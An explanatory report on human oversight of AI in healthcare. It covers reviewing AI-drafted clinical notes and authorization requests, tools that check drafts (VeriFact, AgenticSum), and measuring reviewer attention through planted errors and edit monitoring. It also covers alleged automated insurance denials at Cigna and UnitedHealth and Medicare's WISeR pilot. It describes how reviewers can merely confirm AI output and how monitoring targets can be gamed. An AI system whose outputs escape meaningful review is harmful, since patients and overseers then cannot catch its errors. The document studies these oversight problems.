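CareCo wants Medicare to pay for AI-drafted entries that a clinician or care coordinator approves before they enter the record. Its proposal to PTAC, *Transcript-Cited GenAI Payment Model for Care Coordination*, describes software that transcribes a conversation, drafts the entries, and gives each one a quotation or time stamp. Medicare would pay, for example, $10 for a quality measure such as a depression score, $20 for a change to the care plan, and $35 for a validated diagnosis or social need.

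CareCo argues that this would prevent invented documentation: "If the patient never said it, it cannot be documented." But Joan never said she had eight swollen joints. PTAC notes that clinicians often record findings that nobody spoke aloud, and may not want to say some of them in front of the patient.

A link from a sentence in the draft to its source can't reveal an omission, because a missing sentence has nothing to link from. It can also make a mistake look correct, because a misheard dose links to a transcript that contains the same wrong dose.

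In February, a small PTAC review team found "significant limitations" in the proposal. According to PTAC's *Initial Feedback by the Preliminary Review Team* (2026), the software seemed more likely to improve billing than patient care, and the proposal did not explain how to measure an improvement in safety. These comments are preliminary and do not bind the full committee.

The proposal also shows how easily people approve text without reading it closely. The words "Excellent. Let's now build out Section 4: Beneficiary Impact" appear just before the section on benefits to patients, and read like a chatbot's reply that somebody forgot to delete.

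### Three physicians and 24 reports

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, tested a similar idea on physicians. A language model drafted reports on how well patients with chronic diseases were following their treatment. Each section covered what had happened, why it mattered and what to do next. Charts of the patient's data appeared beside the sentences they supported, so the physician could check and edit everything on one page.

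Three physicians reviewed 24 reports and rated them on 12 questions, where 5 meant as good as their usual manual work. The average was 4.86. They changed an estimated 8.3% of the content and raised one minor safety concern. But they rated the time saved at 4.79, which was not significantly different from no saving.

Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox". The physicians remained fully responsible for the reports, so they felt they had to check everything, however good the draft was. If that is right, a more accurate model will save little time until physicians can safely leave some of the draft unchecked.

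The evidence for this explanation is weak. Nobody timed the reviews, none of the 12 questions covered why physicians checked as much as they did, and the three physicians disagreed about the time saved, with average ratings of 4.00, 5.00 and 5.38. The study also did not measure how many errors they missed, so it does not establish that physicians who feel bound to check everything do it well.

### Checking statements against the record

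A physician could check less if software reliably identified the sentences that needed attention. VeriFact is designed to do this. It splits a document into statements and searches the patient's record for up to 50 facts relevant to each one. A language model then uses those facts to label the statement "supported", "not supported" (contradicted or only partly backed) or "not addressed".

In one example, an AI draft attributed a 77-year-old man's breathing tube to worsening septic shock, a dangerous reaction to infection, but the nurses had written that the tube was for a procedure. VeriFact labelled the draft's sentence "not supported" and showed the conflicting notes. A reviewer could easily miss this mistake because both explanations are plausible.

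Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays, some written by clinicians and others by AI. For each statement, they took the majority view of three clinicians as the right answer and settled disagreements through further review. On the AI summaries, VeriFact agreed with that answer for 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of single claims. Individual clinicians agreed with one another 84.7% of the time on sentences and 88.5% on claims. This comparison slightly favors VeriFact, because a majority view contains fewer individual mistakes than one clinician's opinion.

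Most of the statements were supported, and clinicians found those easy to judge. Agreement fell to between 31% and 34% for statements that at least one clinician had marked "not supported". Part of this drop is automatic, because the calculation leaves out every statement that all three clinicians accepted, but clinicians evidently find it hard to agree on what counts as unsupported. A checker's results can't be more certain than the clinicians' judgements it is tested against.

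VeriFact also treats everything in the record as true and doesn't check for omissions. If Joan's record contained three signed copies of the false statement "tolerates methotrexate well", VeriFact would probably mark a fourth as supported. If the rheumatologist then correctly added that Joan had vomited at 20 mg, the software might flag the new sentence for the reviewer because nothing in the record backed it up.

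*NEJM AI* published the study in December 2025. CAP Today's news round-up *Anthropic introduces Claude for Healthcare* quotes the study's conclusion that VeriFact "can help clinicians verify facts" in AI drafts before they enter the record. That is plausible, but the study compared the software with clinicians and did not test whether clinicians catch more errors when they use it.

### A second model that flags weak passages

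Software can also look for doubtful sentences before a clinician sees the draft. *AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) uses separate stages to shorten the source text, write a summary, flag weakly supported passages and revise them. A supervising stage determines when to stop.

The flagging stage uses the model's attention, the weight it gives to earlier words as it produces each new one. In simplified form, the score for each word is

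attention to the source ÷ total attention

A low score suggests that the model relied more on its own earlier output than on the patient's record. Attention alone can't show that a sentence is true, so the software also tests whether the source supports it.

Piya and Beheshti report that their summaries were more faithful to the source than those written in one step. People judged some of the summaries, but this did not test whether a clinician reviewing them would catch the remaining errors. If the software repairs weak passages without marking them, the clinician never learns which sentences were doubtful.

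The shortening stage creates another risk. It scores each sentence separately and keeps a fixed share of the highest-scoring ones. If it discarded Joan's remark about vomiting, the summary could accurately reflect all the text the drafting model received and still omit that important fact.

### Shorter drafts

A shorter draft leaves less to read and delete. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a Dartmouth study, examines this editing work in replies to patients' messages. The researchers collected 146,000 conversations from a large American health system and set aside 144,000 for training models. They tested the drafts on about 700 cases, 100 of which used partly invented messages.

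For each case, software compared an AI draft with a clinician's reply and estimated what the clinician would have to add and delete. If we count whole sentences, the score works roughly like this:

score = 2 × matching sentences ÷ (sentences in the draft + sentences in the clinician's reply)

Suppose the clinician wants to send four sentences and the draft has ten, two of which match. The clinician must delete eight sentences and write two, which makes ten changes. Starting from a blank page would take only four. The draft still scores 4 ÷ 14, or about 0.29, because the score compares those ten changes with the 14 needed to delete the whole draft and write a new reply. By that comparison, the draft appears to save 29% of the work.

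The best models scored 0.25 to 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues describe as a 25% to 26% reduction in edits. A draft that reduces edits by this measure can still take longer than writing from scratch. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the same warning, but the researchers have not yet timed clinicians editing.

Tim Burdick, a family physician who worked on the study, has the impression that colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that a draft offers a substantial benefit only if clinicians need to edit less than 30% of it, and that editing 75% may take longer than writing the message from scratch.

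How much clinicians edit a draft also depends on their taste. One clinician's reply, used as a draft for another clinician, scored only 0.24, slightly worse than the best AI drafts. Clinicians would rewrite much of what a competent colleague had written, so a heavily edited draft isn't necessarily a bad one.

Drafts can also leave out questions a clinician would ask, and shortening them doesn't fix that. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but models without special instructions did so in 2% of their drafts. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The AI draft mentioned adjusting her diet, and the physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

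### Approving sections and answering questions

Approval could also come in stages, with a clinician approving the history, examination, medication list and plan separately instead of signing the whole document once. Zhang and colleagues suggest this for future systems but did not test it. Staged approval would let a clinic send each section to the person best able to check it, and would record who approved what. But a clinician who signs a whole note without reading it could just as easily approve each section without reading it.

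Other proposals specify what clinicians should check. *Socio-Technical Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (Elsayed, 2026) recommends that they always check medications, problems, the plan and important negatives, such as a statement that the patient has no chest pain. *VERIFY* (Nawab, 2026) proposes a six-item check at signing and sorts errors into four tiers by potential harm. It also lists questions for clinics to ask vendors before buying a scribe. *VERIFY* is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and neither paper reports a trial with clinicians.

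A check at signing may also come too late. If the clinician signs the next morning, a checklist can remind them to check the medications, but it can't bring back a remark about vomiting that they have forgotten.

*The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* proposes direct questions for key assessments, which require more of the clinician than a checklist does. The rheumatologist couldn't skim past a blank with the question "Why does this patient take only 15 mg a week?" Seegmiller and colleagues similarly suggest that software could offer "nudges" instead of text on subjects where clinicians differ.

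Questions also have drawbacks. Someone has to decide which ones to ask, and a clinician who faces 15 of them per note will soon type "failed" just to dismiss the box. They would work best for the few judgements on which a document depends.

### Planted errors

A hospital could measure attention by putting deliberate errors into a few drafts and counting how many its clinicians catch. Airport security services similarly test screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Biro's experiment also used deliberate errors, but only in a simulation.

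Planted errors could also test whether clinicians notice omissions. The software would delete an important sentence from an accurate draft and record whether the clinician put it back. Few other methods would show how often clinicians fail to notice that a draft leaves out a fact like Joan's vomiting.

Measuring one clinician's catch rate this way takes a long time. Suppose a clinician signs 100 notes a week and the hospital plants an error in one of every 50. After ten weeks, the clinician has seen 20 planted errors. If the clinician caught half, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would run from roughly 28% to 72%, which is too wide to tell a careful reviewer from a careless one. Over the same ten weeks, 30 clinicians would see 600 planted errors in total, enough to estimate the department's average to within about four percentage points.

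A planted error must also never reach a patient's record. The software has to remove it when the clinician signs, and a fault in that step would create the kind of mistake the test was meant to prevent. Clinicians might resent the tests, particularly if managers used the results to punish them.

### Monitoring edits and reading time

Record systems can track how much of a draft clinicians change and how long they keep it open. The University of California, Davis monitored edits in the pilot described by Taylor and colleagues, in which physicians left about 15% of drafts unchanged. In *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, Bala (2026), an analyst who writes for a medical billing company, advises practices to track this share and to treat it as a warning sign if a physician stops editing altogether.

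One unchanged note reveals little, but a long run of them reveals more. If each draft independently has a two-thirds chance of being clean, roughly the share at Davis, the chance that 20 in a row are clean is

(2/3)^20 ≈ 0.0003

or about one in 3,300. A physician who signs 20 consecutive drafts unchanged has almost certainly let something through, unless that physician's cases are much simpler than average.

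Clinicians can easily satisfy a target for edits by changing a few commas, or a target for reading time by leaving a draft open.

Audits that compare recordings with signed notes are harder to game. PTAC mentions random audits of this kind as a way to detect unjustified billing, and they could also find clinical errors. But they only work if the hospital keeps the recordings, and Elsayed recommends limiting how long hospitals keep raw audio, to protect patients' privacy.

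The evidence behind these designs varies considerably:

| Design | Evidence so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Links to sources | Three physicians tested a related design with charts; CareCo's version is a proposal | Can't show omissions or confirm unspoken findings |
| Automatic checking against the record | Chung and colleagues compared it with clinicians' labels, not as an aid to signing | Accepts errors already in the record |
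| Second model that flags passages | Piya and Beheshti tested the summaries, not clinicians' reviews | May discard an important remark before drafting |
| Shorter drafts | Clinicians' impressions and estimates of editing | May leave out more |
| Approval by section | Proposal | Several careless clicks replace one |
| Direct questions | Proposal | Clinicians may give empty answers |
| Planted errors | Experiment with 20 physicians and fictitious patients | Slow to measure one person's attention |
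| Monitoring of edits and reading time | Davis measured edits in a pilot | Trivial edits and idle screens look like review |

None of these tests shows that a design makes clinicians catch more errors in the documents they sign. The proposals may still be worth trying, particularly the cheap ones, but a hospital that adopts one should measure its effects.

### A better sign-off for Joan's request

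Joan's authorization request mixes lines that software can match to a source with lines that only her rheumatologist can supply. An improved process would treat them differently. Software would compare the member number, adalimumab dose, prescription dates and tuberculosis test with their sources, and clinic staff would resolve any mismatch. The rheumatologist would spend a few minutes on the rest, on the day of the visit and before seeing a finished draft:

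| Prompt to the rheumatologist | Suggested time |
|---|---|
| Enter the swollen and tender joint counts | 30 seconds |
| Rate Joan's disease activity | 30 seconds |
| Confirm the diagnosis and whether other organs are involved | 30 seconds |
| Explain why she takes only 15 mg of methotrexate | 1 minute |
| Explain why she needs adalimumab now | 1 minute |
| Add anything from the visit that could change the payer's decision | 1 minute |

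These times total four and a half minutes. They are guesses, but they show how the rheumatologist's work would shift from proofreading to supplying facts and judgements. Software would then use the answers to draft the request, and the rheumatologist would check that it reported them correctly.

The process also meets the four conditions. The rheumatologist has the information because they still remember the visit clearly, has the skill to answer, and has time set aside for it. They also have the authority to explain in free text a case that doesn't fit the payer's menu, and could hold the request until a missing fact arrived.

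The question about the 15 mg dose gives the rheumatologist a specific reason to remember the vomiting. If that fails, the last question may still bring it to mind. The rheumatologist could still miss it, but is more likely to remember it when asked either question than when reading a polished letter that appears complete.

### Errors in the lines assumed safe

Critics of selective checking can point out that the simplest lines often contain dangerous errors. The largest group of findings in the August 2026 audit concerned allergies and medication. Bala describes an AI note at Davis that gave the wrong dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. Anyone could catch such an error by comparing the dose with the prescription, but someone has to make the comparison.

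Joan's negative tuberculosis test is another example. Adalimumab can reactivate dormant tuberculosis, so patients have the test before they start the drug. If the software copied an old result or another patient's, the mistake could harm Joan more than a clumsy explanation of why methotrexate failed.

Duke's authorization tool made seven errors in 970 criteria, or about 0.7%. If each of the four matched lines in a request like Joan's had that error rate, about 2.9% of requests would contain at least one mistake. At 40 requests per physician per week, that is roughly one flawed request per physician each week. The true rate could be lower, because matching a member number is easier than assessing many of Duke's criteria. It could also be higher, because Duke tuned its tool on the same cases it used to count errors.

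If clinicians miss two thirds of errors, as they did in Biro's experiment, reading every line would catch about one flawed request every two and a half weeks. Whether that justifies the time depends on how serious the errors are, since a wrong member number delays a claim but a wrong tuberculosis result can put a patient in hospital.

For this reason, clinics should sort lines by possible harm as well as by whether they require judgement. Nawab's four tiers follow the same principle. Joan's rheumatologist should check the tuberculosis result against the original report and confirm the adalimumab dose, even though both are copied, but can leave the member number to staff. Occasional checks of the remaining lines would show whether the rheumatologist can safely skip them.

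Sorting the lines can go wrong. "On methotrexate for seven months" might be sorted as simple arithmetic on prescription dates, but a prescription doesn't prove that Joan took the tablets. If she stopped for three weeks without telling anyone, the software would still calculate seven months correctly from the dates, the staff would find no mismatch, and the rheumatologist would sign a false statement that had been marked as safe.

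## Human review of insurance denials

After the rheumatologist signs Joan's request, the payer's staff and software review it. A medical director, a physician who works for the payer, signs the denial. That signature, like the rheumatologist's, does not show how closely the signer reviewed the document.

### How a payer reaches a determination

Payers review care before treatment (prior authorization), during it (concurrent review), and after it (claims review), according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organization KFF. At each point, the payer may ask whether the care is medically necessary.

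ProPublica, an American news organization, describes the usual path of a claim. Staff enter it into the payer's system, and a nurse screens it. A medical director reviews it before the payer denies it on medical grounds, and then signs the denial.

Payers can use software at any of these steps. They have long used decision trees to generate approvals, and newer tools predict a determination from past ones. In a survey by the association of state insurance regulators, 84% of 93 insurers used AI or machine learning. That figure covers uses from disease management to prior authorization, so it does not show how many insurers use AI to recommend denials.

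A medical director can decide a case by opening the file and weighing the facts, with either answer possible, or can merely release a claim that software has already marked for denial. The medical director in Joan's case opened the file and made the decision. The file gave no reason for her 15 mg dose, so the denial was reasonable on the evidence, although it was wrong. Her denial letter would have looked the same if the medical director had never opened the file.

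### Cigna's PxDx system

Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, has used a system called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") for more than a decade. The news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described it in 2023, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees.

Cigna listed the tests and procedures it accepted for particular diagnoses, and software flagged claims where the procedure didn't match the diagnosis. Medical directors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..."

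Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of these denials in early 2022. His doctor had suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was "not medically necessary". The software had found only that the test was not on the list for his diagnosis code, which anyone with the list could check. The denial letter, which carried a doctor's signature, presented that result as a clinical judgement.

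Denying claims in batches also made small claims worth denying. Processing a denial in the usual way can cost a few hundred dollars, former executives said, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without question. In 2014, it considered adding a test of the autonomic nervous system to the PxDx list. It expected to deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim, which is less than individual review would have cost. Cigna added the test. In another document, it estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

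### What the 1.2 seconds measures

The documents show that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The total comes to

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

for all the doctors together. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average pace.

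The figure is an average over claims that doctors signed in groups, so they may not have looked at any one claim for 1.2 seconds. It also covers only PxDx denials. The Hospitalist, reporting on a lawsuit against Cigna, gives 1.2 seconds as the average processing time for claims under the system, which is broader than what the documents show. It is unclear how many claims PxDx approved. The average also doesn't establish how many denials were wrong, because a denial can be correct even if no doctor read the claim. It does show that the doctors could not have examined patients' records.

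Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. The company did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. It also pointed out that these reviews take place after treatment, so a denial does not withhold care. However, a patient who has to pay $350 for one test may hesitate to have another.

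Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued the company in federal court in California, alleging that it broke state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of claims. Cigna was still fighting a case over PxDx in late September 2026, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter article critical of the insurance industry.

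### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict to estimate how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital. The tool compares the patient with a database of about six million others, whereas PxDx looks up codes on a list.

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. He had a Medicare Advantage plan, a form of Medicare that private insurers run. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. His estate and other patients' families allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care in breach of its insurance agreements.

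The complaint alleges that the tool has an error rate of 90%. HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that the figure comes from appeals:

alleged error rate = denials reversed on appeal ÷ denials appealed

The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Even if every reversal corrected a mistake, the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%, because the other 9,980 denials could all have been right or all wrong. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, which would make the 90% reversal rate too high an estimate of the error rate for denials in general. However, patients with equally strong cases may have been too ill or too confused by the denial letter to appeal.

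An appeal can succeed even when the first reviewer made no mistake. Joan won hers because the rheumatologist supplied a fact the payer had never seen. It's also hard to attribute the reversals to the algorithm, because the approval rate on appeal was only slightly higher when it was involved. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, federal investigators found that about 95% of appealed denials of skilled nursing stays ended in approval, compared with 97% for requests that naviHealth processed. Both figures suggest insurers refuse too much of this care.

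Optum, UnitedHealth's health services arm, says naviHealth's tool "is not used to make coverage determinations", according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. That could be true even if the tool's length-of-stay forecast determined the outcome of most cases in practice. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. On a forecast of 19 days, 1% is less than five hours. Staff would have had more room if the target applied to an average over many patients, but they would still have had a reason to follow the forecast.

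The lawsuit may depend on this distinction between deciding and confirming. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) explains that UnitedHealth's plan materials said clinicians would make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs can therefore argue that UnitedHealth broke its promise without proving the 90% figure.

A judge let part of the case proceed in February 2025. In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce at least some of the documents in six of seven disputed categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. In August, UnitedHealth Group asked in its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) to add the filed rate doctrine as a defence. This doctrine limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has accepted. The plaintiffs replied that the deadline for new defences had passed more than a year earlier.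 The court had not yet decided whether the families could sue on behalf of other patients, and the central allegations remain unproven.

### Software may approve, but a clinician must deny

American regulators have mostly allowed payers to approve requests with software but required a qualified person to make or review any denial on grounds of medical necessity. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage require this, and many insurers voluntarily pledged in 2025 to do the same for prior authorization.

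California's SB 1120, one of the best-known state laws on human review of denials, took effect in January 2025. It bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity and leaves those decisions to licensed professionals. Digital Health Insights reports that KFF had counted nine states with laws on AI in coverage decisions by April 2026. Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists seven enacted that year, some of which KFF may already have counted. Georgia's SB 444, which takes effect in January 2027, explicitly allows insurers to automate tasks with AI.

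The rules differ in what they require of the reviewer beyond being human:

| Rule | Who must deny | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | A health care professional must review the denial | Any algorithm must take account of the patient's circumstances |
| California SB 1120 | A physician or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issues | The reviewer considers the clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances |
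| Illinois | A "clinical peer" | The payer can't rely solely on an automated process |
| Washington SB 5395 | A licensed physician or other licensed health professional | The reviewer evaluates the clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances |
| Alabama SB 63 | Not AI alone | The determination reflects the patient's own clinical circumstances |

A ban on decisions made "solely" by AI is the weakest of these requirements, since a payer could argue that one click by a doctor satisfies it. A medical director who signs 50 unopened denials in ten seconds could not have evaluated any patient's history. Washington's law is much stronger, and PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* calls it perhaps the most comprehensive of the newly enacted laws.

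But Cigna's doctors already worked under similar rules. Many states required insurers' doctors to review medical denials long before there were laws about AI, and Maryland required them to be objective and flexible. Cigna's lawyers still approved PxDx, according to a former executive, and patients learned how it worked only after journalists obtained internal documents. A stricter duty to review denials helps little if regulators never check whether doctors do the reviews. Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect a payer's automated system at any time, which may do more to expose batch signing than another requirement to use clinical judgement.

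State laws also leave many patients unprotected. Most American workers with insurance through their employer are in plans that the employer funds itself, and federal law generally exempts those plans from state insurance rules. The state laws also mostly cover decisions about medical necessity, so they may not stop software from denying a claim because the plan excludes the treatment. Federal law can sometimes protect patients when state law doesn't. KFF describes a case in which the US Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of automatically denying claims in bulk without assessing each patient's medical need. The settlement included a fund to compensate patients.

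### Medicare's WISeR experiment

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has rarely required prior authorization. In January 2026, CMS began testing it in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington for more than a dozen services, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. The test, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), is due to run through 2031.

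Six technology companies review the requests with the help of AI. One is Jeremy Friese's company, Humata Health, which also sells authorization software to clinics. A clinician who doesn't ask for approval in advance can still provide the service, but the claim then goes to review before Medicare pays it.

A human clinician must review every denial. CMS says that licensed clinicians must follow standardized, evidence-based procedures when they recommend against payment (Financial Express, *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*). However, the contractors earn a share of what Medicare saves from denials. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that a contractor loses its payment if the patient wins on appeal. It also earns nothing on a denial if the clinic resubmits the request and gets approval within 120 days, according to the National Law Review. Contractors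 therefore profit only from denials that stand, including those that patients and clinics give up on.

CMS also cuts the pay of contractors with low quality scores, but only by 5% to 10%, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained after suing CMS. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* reports that CMS's actuary had warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

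The first results, published in *JAMA* in October 2026, compare the six states with the rest of the country. Visits for steroid injections fell 15.0% in the first six months, and those for the other services 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Hannah Neprash, who led the study, said nobody can yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary.

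According to the records, two contractors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington, denied more than it approved, and CMS questioned its "denial patterns". A low approval rate doesn't prove that the denials were wrong, because CMS chose these services on suspicion of waste.

Delays were also common. CMS expected answers within three days, but one took 83. Washington hospitals told their state association that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two. Requiring a clinician for every denial does not help patients whose requests go unanswered.

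In Ohio, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software would not be fully ready at launch. Because Medicare would not postpone the start, the company said it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. This risked approving some requests that a proper assessment would have denied, but it would keep care available.

### Why denials get more protection

The main argument for the rule is that a wrong denial can withhold care from someone who needs it. Joan, who had eight swollen joints, waited seven weeks for adalimumab, and no later payment could undo that. If the payer had wrongly approved the drug, it could have caught the mistake when she next needed authorization.

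A request also has a clinician's judgement behind it. If software approves Joan's adalimumab, a rheumatologist has at least decided that she needs it. A denial by software overrules the rheumatologist, even though no clinician has reached the opposite view. This argument is weaker when a clinic's own software submits requests that nobody has read.

Insurers can also make money from wrong denials, because few patients appeal. The cost of individual review helps patients by discouraging insurers from denying cheap care in bulk. If an insurer must spend $300 on a proper review before refusing a $135 test, it will usually pay for the test. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PxDx, saw the cost of review as waste and said that reviewing each claim by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors.

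### The case for faster approvals

Automation can help patients if it speeds up approvals, according to a *Health Affairs* article by Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, and three colleagues. The article also criticizes insurers' oversight of AI. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) summarizes the argument. Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93% of prior authorization requests between 2019 and 2023, so software could approve many of the obvious ones immediately.

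A rule that lets software approve requests but not deny them could also improve the review of difficult requests. Suppose a team spends three minutes on each of 1,000 requests. If software safely approves 700, the team can spend ten minutes on each of the other 300 without working longer. But the rule would not prevent the insurer from keeping reviews at three minutes and employing fewer reviewers.

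Software can find missing information before it leads to a denial. Insurers usually can't see a patient's full record, so they rely on summaries, often written by staff without clinical training. A program that compared Joan's 15 mg dose with the payer's rule about the highest tolerable dose could have prompted the clinic for an explanation on the first day. The Surescripts pilot suggests that better matching can reduce denials, although the company reported its own results.

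Mello complains that insurers "haven't shared the information" that would show whether AI benefits their members. Without it, outsiders can't tell how much insurers use automation to approve requests sooner and how much to deny them more cheaply.

### What wrong approvals cost

Wrong approvals can harm patients. An unnecessary knee operation exposes a patient to infection, and the surgery can't be undone even if the payer recovers its money. For a risky treatment, a mistaken approval may do more harm than a few weeks' delay.

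Skin substitutes can also be very expensive. Medicare spent $10.3 billion on them in 2024, according to Financial Express, citing KFF. The average cost per service had risen from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200. Automatically approving every request that met the written criteria would be risky in a market like this, because sellers would soon learn which facts to include.

This weakens the case for letting software approve everything, but it doesn't justify letting software deny treatment. A payer could have a clinician review requests for costly or dangerous treatments, whatever the software recommends, and let the software approve cheap and safe ones without review. The approve-but-not-deny rule permits this, because it allows automatic approval without requiring it.

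### When reviewers deny by habit

A more serious objection is that the required human reviewer may not change any decisions. Mello and her colleagues warn that insurers' reviewers may lack the time, expertise and incentives to question what AI recommends, so their reviews may not meet several of the conditions for a meaningful review. The tools can also lack important facts. A program that predicts when a patient can leave a rehabilitation hospital rarely has information about whether anyone at home can help, and a reviewer who sees only the program's data won't have it either.

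The rule that software may approve requests but not deny them could even encourage reviewers to defer to it. If software approves every request it can, reviewers know that each remaining case has already failed a test, so the referral itself suggests a denial. Cigna's medical directors had more reason to defer than the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions about mammograms, because Cigna sent the directors a monthly scorecard of their PxDx cases, while nobody was measuring how many cases the radiologists cleared.

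Early figures from Texas are more encouraging. About 62% of WISeR requests there were approved at first, and the share rose to 84% after physicians reviewed the rest, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, which cites the *Washington Post*. Physicians approved 22 of every 38 requests they reviewed, or about 58%, whereas they would have approved almost none if they had merely confirmed the first result. The figures don't show whether the remaining 16% should have been refused, and a first stage that fails to approve so many valid requests also causes delays.

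Reviewing a case individually doesn't guarantee a good decision either. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor reviewed his case and upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without the test. An outside doctor overturned the decision seven months after the blood test.

Regulators could look for clinicians who approve denials out of habit by requiring payers to report how often their clinicians reject the software's suggestion. A rate near zero would mean either that the software is almost always right or that the clinicians are only confirming its results. Planting clearly valid requests among those marked for denial would help show which. In June 2026, members of Congress asked CMS for WISeR's approval, denial and appeal rates in each state, according to the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026). Those rates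 would show how often patients are refused, but not whether clinicians read the files.

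## Graduated autonomy by payer and procedure

Payers already let software approve some requests without human review. A clinic could likewise let software send some requests without a clinician reading them, if it had good evidence that those requests were accurate. Graduated autonomy means gradually reducing human review for defined categories of work as evidence of reliability accumulates, and restoring it when reliability falls. For authorization requests, a category could be one procedure and one payer, such as adalimumab requests to Joan's insurer.

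### Four levels of review for an authorization request

| Level | What the software does | What people do before the request goes out | What people do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Finds the payer's criteria and the matching records | Staff or a clinician write the request, and the clinician signs it | Deal with the payer's reply |
| Full check | Also drafts the request | A clinician checks every line and signs | Deal with the payer's reply |
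| Split check | Drafts the request and marks the source of each line | Staff check the copied and computed lines; the clinician checks and signs the observed and judged ones | Audit some of the lines that staff checked |
| Sampled audit | Drafts and submits the request | Nothing, unless the software holds the request | Compare a random sample of requests with the records |

Even at the sampled audit level, the software could include only judgements that a clinician had already recorded in a signed note. If Joan's note did not explain her 15 mg dose, the software would have to hold the request and ask the rheumatologist. The clinic's software would send complete requests but pass doubtful ones to a person, just as many payers' software is allowed to approve a request but must leave a denial to a clinician.

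The clinician's signature on the note would still cover the judgements in it. Signing the request as well would wrongly suggest that someone had read it, so the clinic would need the payer to accept requests marked as assembled by software.

*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes a similar progression for clinical AI in general. Software would first flag discrepancies, then make recommendations for people to review, and finally act in clearly defined cases under continued supervision. Each step would require accumulated evidence. The framework is conceptual, and some of its authors work for a vendor. A clinic applying it to authorization requests would still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

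### Why the level should vary

The payer's criteria affect how much software can do. Software can count the months if the criterion is "at least three months of methotrexate", but a clinician has to explain why a dose is "the highest dose the patient can tolerate". The same drug could therefore suit a sampled audit with one payer and need a split check with another.

The stakes also differ between procedures. A mistake in a request for a new sleep apnoea mask may keep a patient on the old mask for a few more nights, while a wrong tuberculosis result in Joan's request could lead to a serious infection.

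Some errors are also easier to reverse than others. A clinic can correct a form in minutes, but a surgeon can't undo an operation that a false statement about physiotherapy helped to justify. Delays like Joan's can be irreversible too.

The kind of statement determines how well an audit can measure errors, because two auditors may disagree about a judged line.

If these factors point to different levels, the clinic should use the most cautious one. Three illustrative requests show how this would work:

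| Request | Payer's criteria | Possible harm from an error | Judgement needed | Highest suitable level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement sleep apnoea mask | Diagnosis and proof of use | A few nights with the old mask | None beyond the signed note | Sampled audit |
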